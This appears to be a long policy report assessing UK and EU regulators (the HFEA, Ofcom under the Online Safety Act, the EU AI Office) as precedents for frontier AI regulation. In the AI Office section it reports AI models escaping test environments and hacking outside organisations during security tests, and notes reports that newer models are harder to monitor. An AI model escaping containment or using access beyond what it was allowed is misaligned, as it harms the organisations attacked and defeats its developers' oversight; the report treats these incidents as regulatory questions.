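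The objection is more familiar in the United States, where the Supreme Court now puts more weight on a statute's wording. Justice Scalia complained that purposive interpretation was easy to manipulate and let judges pursue their own agendas. *The Significance of Purpose in Purposive Construction of Legislation* (Sales, 2025) tries to answer him. Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, argues that judges should start from Parliament's words and accept only good evidence of its purpose. He says Parliament cannot legislate in enough detail to make context unnecessary, and that strict literalism also defeats its intentions. In a 1967 case, the Law Lords denied compensation to a workman who fell while mending a neon sign on a cinema, because he was repairing something attached to a building and not the building itself.

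The 2003 ruling is easier to defend than the one in 2005. A literal reading of the Act would have left the most controversial kind of embryo unregulated, and it is hard to believe that anyone in Parliament wanted this in 1990. Bringing cloned embryos under the Act also allowed the HFEA to license research on them, which Parliament might have refused in 1990. But by 2001 Parliament had approved regulations adding research into serious diseases to the permitted purposes, knowing that some of this research might use cloned embryos.

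In 2005 the purpose of the Act gave much less guidance, because protecting embryos and helping patients favoured different answers. The American legal scholar William Eskridge, whom Sales quotes, warned that statutes often have conflicting purposes, or purposes so general that they support several readings. The Law Lords avoided choosing between the two goals by relying on Parliament's decision to create the HFEA for questions of this kind. That inference is reasonable for a specialist licensing body, but the same reasoning would support almost any power that such a body claimed.

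### The HFEA's defeats

The HFEA lost a prominent case in the Court of Appeal in 1997, *R v. Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, ex parte Blood*. Stephen Blood caught meningitis in February 1995, and doctors took sperm from him at his wife Diane's request while he was in a coma. He died without giving written consent. The HFEA refused to let Diane use the sperm in Britain or take it to Belgium for treatment.

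The judges agreed that the HFEA could not allow treatment in Britain, because the Act required written consent. But the Act gave the HFEA broad discretion over exporting the sperm, with no express limits. The judges found that the HFEA had overlooked two points. Mrs Blood had a right under European law to receive medical treatment in another member state, so the HFEA needed a good reason to obstruct her. The HFEA had also worried about setting a precedent, but the situation should not arise again, because the judgment made clear that nobody could lawfully store sperm without written consent. The Court of Appeal said that courts should be "slow to interfere" with the HFEA's decisions, but it told the HFEA to reconsider. The HFEA then allowed the export, and Mrs Blood had two sons.

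The HFEA lost a similar case in the Court of Appeal, *Mr and Mrs M v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2016). A couple wanted to send their late daughter's eggs to an American clinic so that her mother could carry a grandchild. *Medicine* (New Law Journal, 2016) reports that the HFEA had misstated the evidence about the daughter's wishes.

In a more hostile dispute, the HFEA obtained warrants from a magistrate in January 2007 and searched two London clinics run by Mohamed Taranissi, a prominent fertility doctor. The clinics challenged the warrants in the High Court and won. None of these defeats reduced the HFEA's remit. The judges objected to how it had used its powers in each case, and it could make a new decision in the two export cases.

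### Parliament's revision in 2008

Purposive interpretation still left some doubt about the HFEA's remit. In 2006 the HFEA had to decide whether the Act covered hybrids made by putting a human nucleus into an animal's egg. According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Select Committee on Science and Technology Fifth Report*, one of the HFEA's committees concluded in May that these were embryos under the Act, the HFEA took legal advice in July, and researchers applied for licences in November. The researchers did not receive the licences until January 2008.

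The government had announced a review of the Act in 2004, and the UK Government's *Review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act* (2006) set out its proposals. The resulting Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 brought hybrids under licence, with the same 14-day limit. It also dealt with both Quintavalle cases:

- The amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", without mentioning fertilisation. Under *Activities governed by the Act*, clinics can place only "permitted" embryos in a woman, which excludes cloned ones.
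- Clinics may test embryos only for purposes on a list. Tissue typing to help a seriously ill sibling is on it, but choosing a child's sex for social reasons is not.

Parliament therefore accepted the result of both cases but took back much of the discretion that the Law Lords had recognised in 2005. It could do this without rushing because the courts had kept the system running, whereas it had to legislate in a hurry after the High Court's ruling on cloning.

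### Why the broad wording worked

The HFEA's success in court owed a lot to who was suing. Railroads and chemical companies sued to escape regulation that cost them money. In the Quintavalle cases, the people challenging the HFEA's powers wanted less embryo research, while the clinics and scientists it regulated mostly wanted the HFEA to win. When a clinic owner fought the HFEA over search warrants, the HFEA lost. The two Quintavalle victories are therefore weak evidence of how a frontier AI regulator's broad powers would hold up against a rich company trying to avoid them.

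The British style of review helped the broad reading prevail but did not guarantee it. In both Quintavalle cases the first judge ruled against that reading, so the law was less certain than the two unanimous final rulings suggest. An American court that focused on the words "where fertilisation is complete" might easily have agreed with the first judge in the cloning case.

The absolute prohibitions made it easier for judges to trust the HFEA with other decisions. The 14-day limit was especially useful because laboratories could count days without settling the moral status of an embryo, which people can argue about indefinitely. For 25 years the limit also stopped almost nothing that scientists were able to do, because until 2016 no laboratory had reported keeping a human embryo alive for much more than a week. A clear limit on AI models would probably affect developers much sooner.

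Licensing helped the HFEA as it had helped the NRC. Working without a licence was a crime, so clinics had to wait for permission. But licensing covered only activities within the Act, and it stopped applying to cloned embryos as soon as the High Court read the definition of an embryo narrowly. There were only about a hundred clinics, which made inspection manageable but probably had little effect on how judges read the Act.

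The political settlement behind the HFEA is the hardest part to copy. Deech, who chaired the HFEA from 1994 to 2002, argues in *Ethics, embryos and infertility* that Britain tends to subdue moral disputes by legislating and giving Parliament "the ultimate answer". Baroness Thornton reminded the House of Lords in 2011 that the legislation behind the HFEA had taken more than 200 hours of scrutiny and debate, according to the Progress Educational Trust. She was opposing a government plan to abolish the regulator, and ministers dropped the plan in 2013.

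The HFEA's record on patient safety is less impressive than its record in court. The biggest health risk from IVF is a multiple pregnancy, and in the 1990s about a quarter of British IVF births were twins or triplets. The HFEA limited the number of embryos that clinics could implant, but the multiple birth rate fell steeply only after it began setting targets for clinics in 2009, reaching about 6% in 2019.

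## Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting and post in the United Kingdom. The Online Safety Act 2023 made its job much larger by adding most websites and apps where British users can see what other people post. Ofcom now oversees more than 100,000 companies, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold*. Websites don't need a licence, so Ofcom has to find the companies that break the rules and make them comply, even if they have no staff or property in Britain.

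### Duties, codes and categories

The Act mainly targets "user-to-user services", where users can come across content generated by other users. It also covers search engines and sites that publish pornography. In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, the High Court judge Johnson (2025) summarised the main duties. Every user-to-user service must assess and reduce the risks from illegal content, let users report it and run a complaints procedure. Services that children are likely to use have further duties towards them, and any site that allows pornography must use "highly effective" age checks.

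These duties are broad, and Ofcom fills in the detail through codes of practice. A company that follows the relevant code counts as complying with the duty. It may use other methods but must be ready to defend them. A cautious company can therefore follow the code without worrying about what the duty itself means, whereas the railroads could not be sure what made a rate "reasonable and just".

The heaviest duties fall on Category 1, which covers the largest services. The government added these duties in place of its planned rules to protect adults from "legal but harmful" content. Category 1 services must offer adults a way to verify their identity and to filter out unverified users. They must also protect journalism and political debate, apply their own terms consistently and publish transparency reports. Two lower categories carry fewer extra duties.

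Ofcom can demand information, enter premises and audit a company. It can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court for "business disruption measures", which are orders requiring payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

### Which aims come first

The Act's opening section calls for a higher standard of protection for children than for adults, but Parliament ranked no other interests. The section also aims to protect freedom of expression and privacy, but it doesn't specify how much safety Ofcom may give up for either. Age checks bring these aims into conflict, because adults have to prove their age, often with a document or a face scan, to visit a site they would rather visit anonymously.

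The Act usually settles such conflicts through proportionality. Many duties require only "proportionate" systems, and the measures in Ofcom's codes must be proportionate and technically feasible. Johnson pointed out that the duty to let adults filter out unverified users has no such limit, although Ofcom may be able to soften it through the code.

Ofcom's duty to consider economic growth comes from a different statute, the Deregulation Act 2015, which requires many British regulators to "have regard to" the desirability of promoting growth. Ministers extended this duty to Ofcom in 2024. Ofcom may still decide against growth after considering it, and under government guidance, regulators should not pursue growth at the expense of necessary protections. Free expression has much stronger legal protection, because the Human Rights Act generally makes it unlawful for a public body to restrict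 it disproportionately.

Parliament also required Ofcom, under the Communications Act 2003, to resolve conflicts between its general duties in the way it thinks best in each case. *Chevron* once gave American agencies similar freedom.

### From Royal Assent to enforcement

The Act became law on 26 October 2023, but most of it took effect in stages:

- January 2025: duties began for sites that publish their own pornography, and Ofcom announced checks on them in Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025).
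- March 2025: the first codes, on illegal content, became enforceable, almost 17 months after Royal Assent.
- July 2025: the main duties to protect children began, including age checks on every site that allows pornography.
- July 2026: Ofcom published its register of the largest services and draft codes for Category 1.
- 2027: the earliest year in which the Category 1 codes can take effect.

Parliament built much of this delay into the Act. Before any provider could owe a Category 1 duty, Ofcom had to research how content spreads and advise ministers, who then had to write regulations and get both Houses to approve them. Ofcom could then draw up the register and write the codes. Frontier AI developers would probably release several generations of models during a process that long.

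Enforcement grew quickly once the first codes were in force. By mid-October 2025, Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps (Ofcom, 2025). A year later it had opened 40 investigations covering more than 100 services, according to Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act*. Ofcom's online safety director, Griffiths (2026), told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act*, that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

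Two weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that of the sites whose owners had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged, according to a report by the political website Guido Fawkes quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026).

Judging Ofcom by its unpaid fines understates its influence, because some companies changed their sites without paying. In September 2026 a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026). Others complied before they were fined, including Youngtek Solutions, which runs four pornography sites and stopped breaching the rules in September 2025, eight months before its £600,000 fine. Ofcom had begun investigating dozens of sites within days of the July 2025 deadline, and the investigations alone may have persuaded some owners to comply.

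Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator closed investigations after other providers took steps to leave the British market. Fapello, another pornography site, introduced age checks, withdrew them and then blocked British visitors in January 2026. Ofcom later fined it £630,000 anyway, mostly for the four months in which it had broken the rules.

### Has the Act reduced harm?

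Ofcom says that all ten of Britain's most popular pornography sites and most of the top hundred now comply, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement*. But children may be using other sites. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, told Parliament that in June 2026 non-compliant sites took seven of the top ten places in a search for free pornography. It also says Pornhub's British traffic fell by 77%. According to Ofcom's data, use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a visitor's location, has almost doubled since the Act took effect.

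Aylo loses money when visitors go elsewhere, and it wants age checks to happen on people's devices instead of its sites. Its search results are still a plausible warning that strict rules for large sites can send traffic to worse ones. None of these figures measures how much pornography children see. The visitors Pornhub lost and the new VPN users could both be mostly adults who refused to prove their age.

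Ofcom has also credited its enforcement with significant improvements in how services tackle child sexual abuse imagery. Better detection on those services is an achievement, but people who share such images can also move to other services. Surveys that asked children the same questions before and after July 2025 would be better evidence than a count of compliant sites, though they could not fully separate the Act's effect from other changes in children's habits.

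### Wikipedia and the Category 1 rules

The first major lawsuit concerned the thresholds for Category 1. In February 2024 Ofcom advised ministers to cover services whose content can spread quickly and widely. A service would qualify if it had a "content recommender system" and more than 34 million British users, or more than 7 million if it also let users forward or share content. Ministers adopted this advice in regulations a year later.

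The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, feared that the site would qualify by accident. About 26 million people in Britain use Wikipedia each month, but they mostly look for a particular article instead of scrolling through recommended posts. But the regulations defined a recommender system as almost any algorithm that affects how users come across each other's content. That might include the New Pages Feed, a tool that helps volunteer moderators check new articles. The foundation said the identity rules could not work on an encyclopaedia where one article may have hundreds of anonymous editors. To avoid the rules, it might have to turn away about three-quarters of Wikipedia's British readers.

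Wikimedia and one of its editors asked the High Court to overturn the regulations on four grounds, and Johnson rejected all of them in August 2025:

- They argued that the minister had failed to consider how recommender systems really spread content. Johnson held that the Act required only a general assessment, and that the minister had made one.
- They argued that the thresholds were irrational because they caught low-risk services. Johnson accepted that the thresholds were imperfect, but nobody had produced a worked-out alternative that was better.
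- They argued that the regulations breached human rights, including free expression. Johnson refused to hear this claim because neither side had asked him to decide whether Wikipedia was in Category 1 at all, so the claimants could not show that the regulations harmed them.
- They argued that the minister should have treated a charity differently from profit-making social media companies. Johnson refused this claim for the same reason, and found nothing in the Act that limited it to companies seeking profit.

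Johnson put much more of the burden on the challengers than the Fifth Circuit had in the American asbestos case. He was also more willing to accept a broad rule in a technical field, partly because ministers could amend it later. A British court following this reasoning would probably accept a threshold based on computing power, even though it would catch some harmless AI models and miss some dangerous ones.

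The case also exposed a gap in Ofcom's powers. Officials had considered ways to exclude Wikipedia but did not want to change the definition without more research. Ofcom told them it had no statutory power to do that research until the first regulations were in force. Ministers therefore had to choose between an untested exception and a definition they knew might be too wide.

Johnson warned that his ruling did not give Ofcom and ministers a "green light" to impose rules that would seriously impede Wikipedia. If they did, Wikimedia could sue again. Wikimedia UK (2025), a related charity, took some comfort from his recognition of Wikipedia's value. In July 2026 Ofcom decided that Wikipedia did not currently qualify for Category 1, but put it on a watch list.

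The lawsuit may have encouraged that decision, as Mondaq suggests, but Johnson had already identified several readings of the regulations that would exclude Wikipedia, and Ofcom might have adopted one without being sued. The wider scheme still went ahead, and Ofcom's register lists 11 Category 1 services, including Facebook, YouTube, X and Reddit. Ofcom published it 11 months after the judgment, so the litigation can explain only part of the wait.

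Several services have since appealed to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court, against Ofcom's decisions to put them in a category. Others are seeking judicial review of the fees Ofcom charges and its use of its information powers. These cases will test Ofcom more severely than the dispute over whether Wikipedia might be put in a category in future.

### 4chan and Kiwi Farms

The second well-known lawsuit began in Washington and involved two American sites, 4chan, a message board where most users post anonymously, and Kiwi Farms, a discussion forum. Neither has staff or property in Britain. In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its worldwide revenue and its assessment of the risks from illegal content. When 4chan did not answer, Ofcom threatened to fine it.

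The two companies sued in August 2025, asking the federal court to declare the Act unenforceable against them, as Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025) reports. They relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They also argued that Ofcom should have sent its demands through the treaty procedure for legal requests instead of by email, according to Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*.

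Ofcom continued to enforce the Act while the case was pending. In October 2025 it fined 4chan £20,000, its first fine under the Act, plus daily penalties that totalled £6,000. In March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks.

On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from being sued, but one exception is for commercial activity. Contreras rejected the companies' claim that Ofcom was engaged in such activity (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He wrote that the companies were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

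The judge did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect the fines in the United States. American courts do not have to enforce another country's penalties. If Ofcom tried to collect, 4chan could raise its free speech arguments again as a defence. Ofcom's position against a company like 4chan is therefore similar to that of the Interstate Commerce Commission before 1906, because a court asked to enforce the regulator's order may reopen the whole dispute.

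*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by 4chan's lawyer (Byrne, 2026), treats this as a victory. It quotes Dawes telling MPs that if foreign courts obstruct Ofcom, at some point it may be that "we won't be able to recover that money". She was conceding that some fines may go unpaid, not that the Act does not apply. Ofcom can still ask a British court to have a site blocked in Britain, whatever an American court rules.

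Griffiths told the Lords committee that Ofcom can seek a blocking order only while a site is breaking its duties. A company can therefore block British visitors, ignore its fine and reopen the site later. Ofcom suggested that Parliament allow blocking orders for non-payment alone, and orders in advance against sites that could easily return. It also suggested a new power to make companies act at once in urgent cases, because going to court is slow. Members of the US Congress have proposed the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, either of which would let Americans sue foreign regulators such as Ofcom over orders of this kind.

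A large AI developer would have more to lose than 4chan, because it probably has British customers, offices and bank accounts. Ofcom expects the biggest technology companies to pay their fines. A small foreign company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download could be much harder to reach, and blocking its website would do little about copies already downloaded.

### Criticism from both sides

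Campaigners and lawmakers complained that Ofcom was too slow (Hersey, 2026, *Will platforms see UK online safety enforcement step up a gear*). Some newspapers and peers also criticised its caution, according to *Lessons in online safety* by the law firm Slaughter and May. These critics had a good argument, since Ofcom's early fines fell mostly on small foreign companies and none fell on the services that most British children use.

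Ofcom replies that it chose small services because some posed particular risks, and that formal investigations are only part of its work. It also uses warning letters, information requests and talks with companies. In May 2026 several of the largest services agreed to new measures against grooming after Ofcom publicly demanded them. These agreements could protect more children than a fine on an obscure website, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether companies keep them.

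Ofcom has since moved on to larger companies. In September it opened an investigation into whether Aylo keeps children off Pornhub (Ofcom, 2026). Fear of losing in court may have been one reason for its caution in 2025. That year it told the Lords committee that it works in a "highly litigious environment" and that it intends to "use our teeth".

Other critics see a threat to free speech, especially when Ofcom applies British law to American websites. Ofcom answers that it is protecting people in Britain and that a foreign service can avoid the Act by not serving them. The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator* reports that, after the Washington ruling, an Ofcom spokesperson said the court had acknowledged the regulator's right to investigate breaches of British law. That overstates the ruling, which was based on Ofcom's immunity and did not decide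 the constitutional questions.

The objection is stronger when it concerns lawful speech. Age checks discourage adults from visiting legal sites, and a company that finds compliance too expensive may block all UK users, as Fapello did. Ofcom's codes must include safeguards for free expression, but these cannot help users once a site has blocked them.

### Britain and a frontier AI regulator

The Online Safety Act can cover AI chatbots, for example if they search the web or let users share their output with each other. Ofcom (2026) gave an update in October on its investigation into Grok, the AI chatbot on X. But the Act deals with online services and their content, and does not regulate how developers train models or test them for dangerous capabilities.

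No other British regulator has that job. Since 2023 the government's policy has been to leave AI to existing regulators, each within its own field. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with developers but has no statutory power to demand access or delay a release.

The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. It had not done so by 7 September 2026, when its *Artificial intelligence update* listed no frontier AI bill. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had proposed a new AI authority, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

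On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its recommendations do not bind ministers. The committee is mainly concerned with how AI affects people's rights, an issue that extends well beyond frontier models. A bill that followed its advice could therefore create a regulator with a remit nearly as wide as Ofcom's.

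## The EU's AI Office

The AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The rules are part of the AI Act, a 2024 law that also covers many other uses of AI. Developers have had to follow the general-purpose rules since August 2025, but the Office could not investigate or punish anyone until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, fine the developer and restrict or recall the model. By early December 2026 it had publicly used only its power to demand information.

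### A department of the Commission

The European Commission (2024) set up the Office inside its own digital department and required it to follow that department's annual plan. The powers legally belong to the Commission, the EU's executive, whose 27 members also set industrial policy and oversee trade negotiations. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but no rule protects the Office from the commissioners.

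Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission could respond by delaying a case against an American developer or accepting weak promises from it, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that trade was the reason.

An independent agency would have had a different weakness, since any power to decide how much AI risk to tolerate would probably have been challenged in court. In *Meroni* (1958) the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limited how much discretion European institutions could delegate to outside bodies. In 2014 it upheld the EU financial markets agency's power to ban short selling in emergencies, partly because the law closely defined that power.

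The Office also shares the old Atomic Energy Commission's problem of promoting the technology it regulates. The European Commission lists both enforcement and promoting an "innovative ecosystem" among the Office's tasks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says the top priority is to speed up the creation of Europe's own models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The AEC wanted the companies it licensed to succeed, whereas many of the companies the Office supervises compete with the European ones it wants to help. The Office could therefore be too harsh as easily as too lenient, and an American developer that loses a case will probably accuse it of protectionism.

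The Act does not settle such conflicts. Article 1 lists the Act's aims without ranking them: to improve the single market, encourage the use of trustworthy AI, support innovation, and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. As with Ofcom, the main test is proportionality, so the Commission must show that a measure goes no further than necessary.

### Which models, and which duties

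A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

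The Act imposes heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that standard changes as models improve, the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the main American laws. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and can amend the threshold without new legislation.

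Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate it using methods that reflect the "state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks to the EU, including those from the model's development;
- report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay";
- ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

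The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026).

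### A code for the open terms

The duty to "mitigate" risks is the least clear requirement, because the Act doesn't say how much a risk must be reduced. "State of the art" and "adequate" are also open to dispute, as is whether damage a model causes during a test counts as a "serious incident".

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in the drafting, and Uuk counts more than twenty signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires a developer to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and to go ahead with a model only if the risks meet them. The Office then judges whether the criteria are good enough.

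A company can cite the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but unlike with Ofcom's codes, following it does not automatically count as compliance. Only formal European technical standards will create a legal presumption that a developer who follows them complies.

The code also has vague terms. One commitment requires a "healthy risk culture" and "appropriate" resources for the people who manage systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret that commitment.

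The Commission may also be tempted to treat the code as law. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen calls testing by outside experts an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 requires testing but does not specify who must do it. The detailed requirement for independent evaluators comes from the code, so Meta could argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

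### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The most urgent dispute is over two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers think this puts the tests beyond the Office's reach. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act's definition describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape probably does not count as one.

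The Commission has a good reply in Article 55, which expressly includes risks that stem from development. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion also ends when a model goes on sale, and one of the OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship, according to The Next Web. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a developer builds on the same large training run as one model, so an unreleased version could be part of a model already on the market.

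The Commission's case looks strong for released models and much less certain for new ones. European judges, like the Law Lords in the embryo cases, read a law in light of its purpose. They might hesitate to accept that a duty to reduce the risks of development starts only when development is over. But they would also have to give some effect to the exclusion, which Parliament and the member states wrote in plain words.

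### From a question to a recall

The Office's powers form a rough sequence:

- Information. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Evaluation. If the answers are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's interface or to the source code.
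- Measures. Under Article 93 the Commission can require a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Fines. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, ignoring a required measure, refusing access or giving misleading information.

Article 93 expressly allows the Commission to recall a model, so the Commission does not have to infer that power from a word like "regulate", as President Trump tried to do with tariffs. But the article is badly drafted. Its clause on compliance covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54 but omits the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can require a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". The recall clause has no such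 condition, so a recall need only meet the general requirement of being "necessary and appropriate". A developer could argue that a recall, as the harshest measure, cannot be easier to justify than mitigation.

These articles also do not provide for an emergency order during an evaluation, unlike the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which allows interim measures.

The Commission's power to question staff is also unclear. Orrick (2024), a law firm, concluded that the Act generally gives the Commission no direct power to conduct interviews or inspections. But AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations. The Commission should have no difficulty holding voluntary interviews, but it would need a firmer legal basis to compel staff to attend.

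### The first four months

Before August, the Office depended on developers' goodwill. In March, an official complained that the larger developers hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on the 26th. Virkkunen later said that roughly ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and roughly twenty received questions about copyright. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation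 and monitoring models after release. Recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says the Office titled the document "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about certain AI systems that the Office also supervises, but it can be fined for a misleading reply. For models, Article 91 requires the developer to supply the information. The title could still cause a dispute if a developer refused to answer.

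On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their house in order and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself, according to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026).

On 6 November the Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen said both had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still had no complete picture. The Office asked how many times models had escaped, whether this had affected the EU, and what each company had changed afterwards. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.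 KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November.

Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any model evaluation, required measure, market restriction or fine.

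In November, the Office was still collecting basic facts about the incidents, which happened before or just as it gained its powers. Four months is a short time in which to judge a regulator, and regulators normally start by asking questions, but an Office that needs months to establish what happened would struggle to stop an escape in progress.

### Staff and scientific advice

The AI Office has more than 125 employees, but most do not work on AI safety. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that 40 of its 140 staff did, according to Agence Europe. The specialist unit has 37 officials, though The Next Web counts 36. AP describes a team of 38 as "additional" staff but was probably counting the same people.

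That is nearly four officials for each of the ten or so companies questioned about safety, which is workable if the officials are good enough. Recruiting them has been hard. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU digital policy but had not worked directly on AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser.

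The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Panel members must not have ties to AI providers. The panel can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation of the model. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the panel also contributed questions to the requests about the summer's incidents.

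Several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the Office to rely less on what developers report about themselves. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter, they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. That capacity would also help the Commission in court, where it has to produce evidence for its conclusions.

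### How the EU's courts would review a decision

A developer has two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul a Commission decision. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

The judges decide for themselves what the Act means, but they defer more to the Commission on complex technical assessments. There, they check whether the Commission followed the right procedure, gave adequate reasons, stated the facts correctly and avoided a "manifest error". They also check whether the evidence is reliable, complete and able to support the conclusion, a test the Court of Justice set out in the merger case *Tetra Laval* (2005).

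*Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) shows how much caution this allows. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it might make bacteria resistant to human medicines, although its own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban. It held that the EU could act before anyone had proved the danger, as long as the risk was more than hypothetical, and could depart from its scientists' advice if it gave scientific reasons of comparable quality. A recall of an AI model after a serious warning from the scientific panel would be easier to defend than that ban.

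Even under limited review, a court can overturn a regulator's technical decision. In 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer. The experts had based a key calculation on a particle density that did not account for how the particles clump together. In 2025 the Court of Justice found that the General Court had gone too far in part of its review, but upheld the annulment. A court could annul an AI Office decision for similar reasons if it relied on a flawed test of a model's capabilities.

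For fines, the judges have full powers and can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

A lawsuit does not suspend the decision. To keep a model on sale in the meantime, a developer must show that it has a serious case and that waiting for a judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The judge then weighs the competing interests. Financial loss rarely qualifies, because a court can usually award compensation later. Pfizer asked for a suspension in 1999 and failed. An AI developer might argue that after two years outside Europe it would lose a market position that no payment could restore, but the judge would weigh safety heavily against a suspension.

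### Early cases under the Digital Services Act

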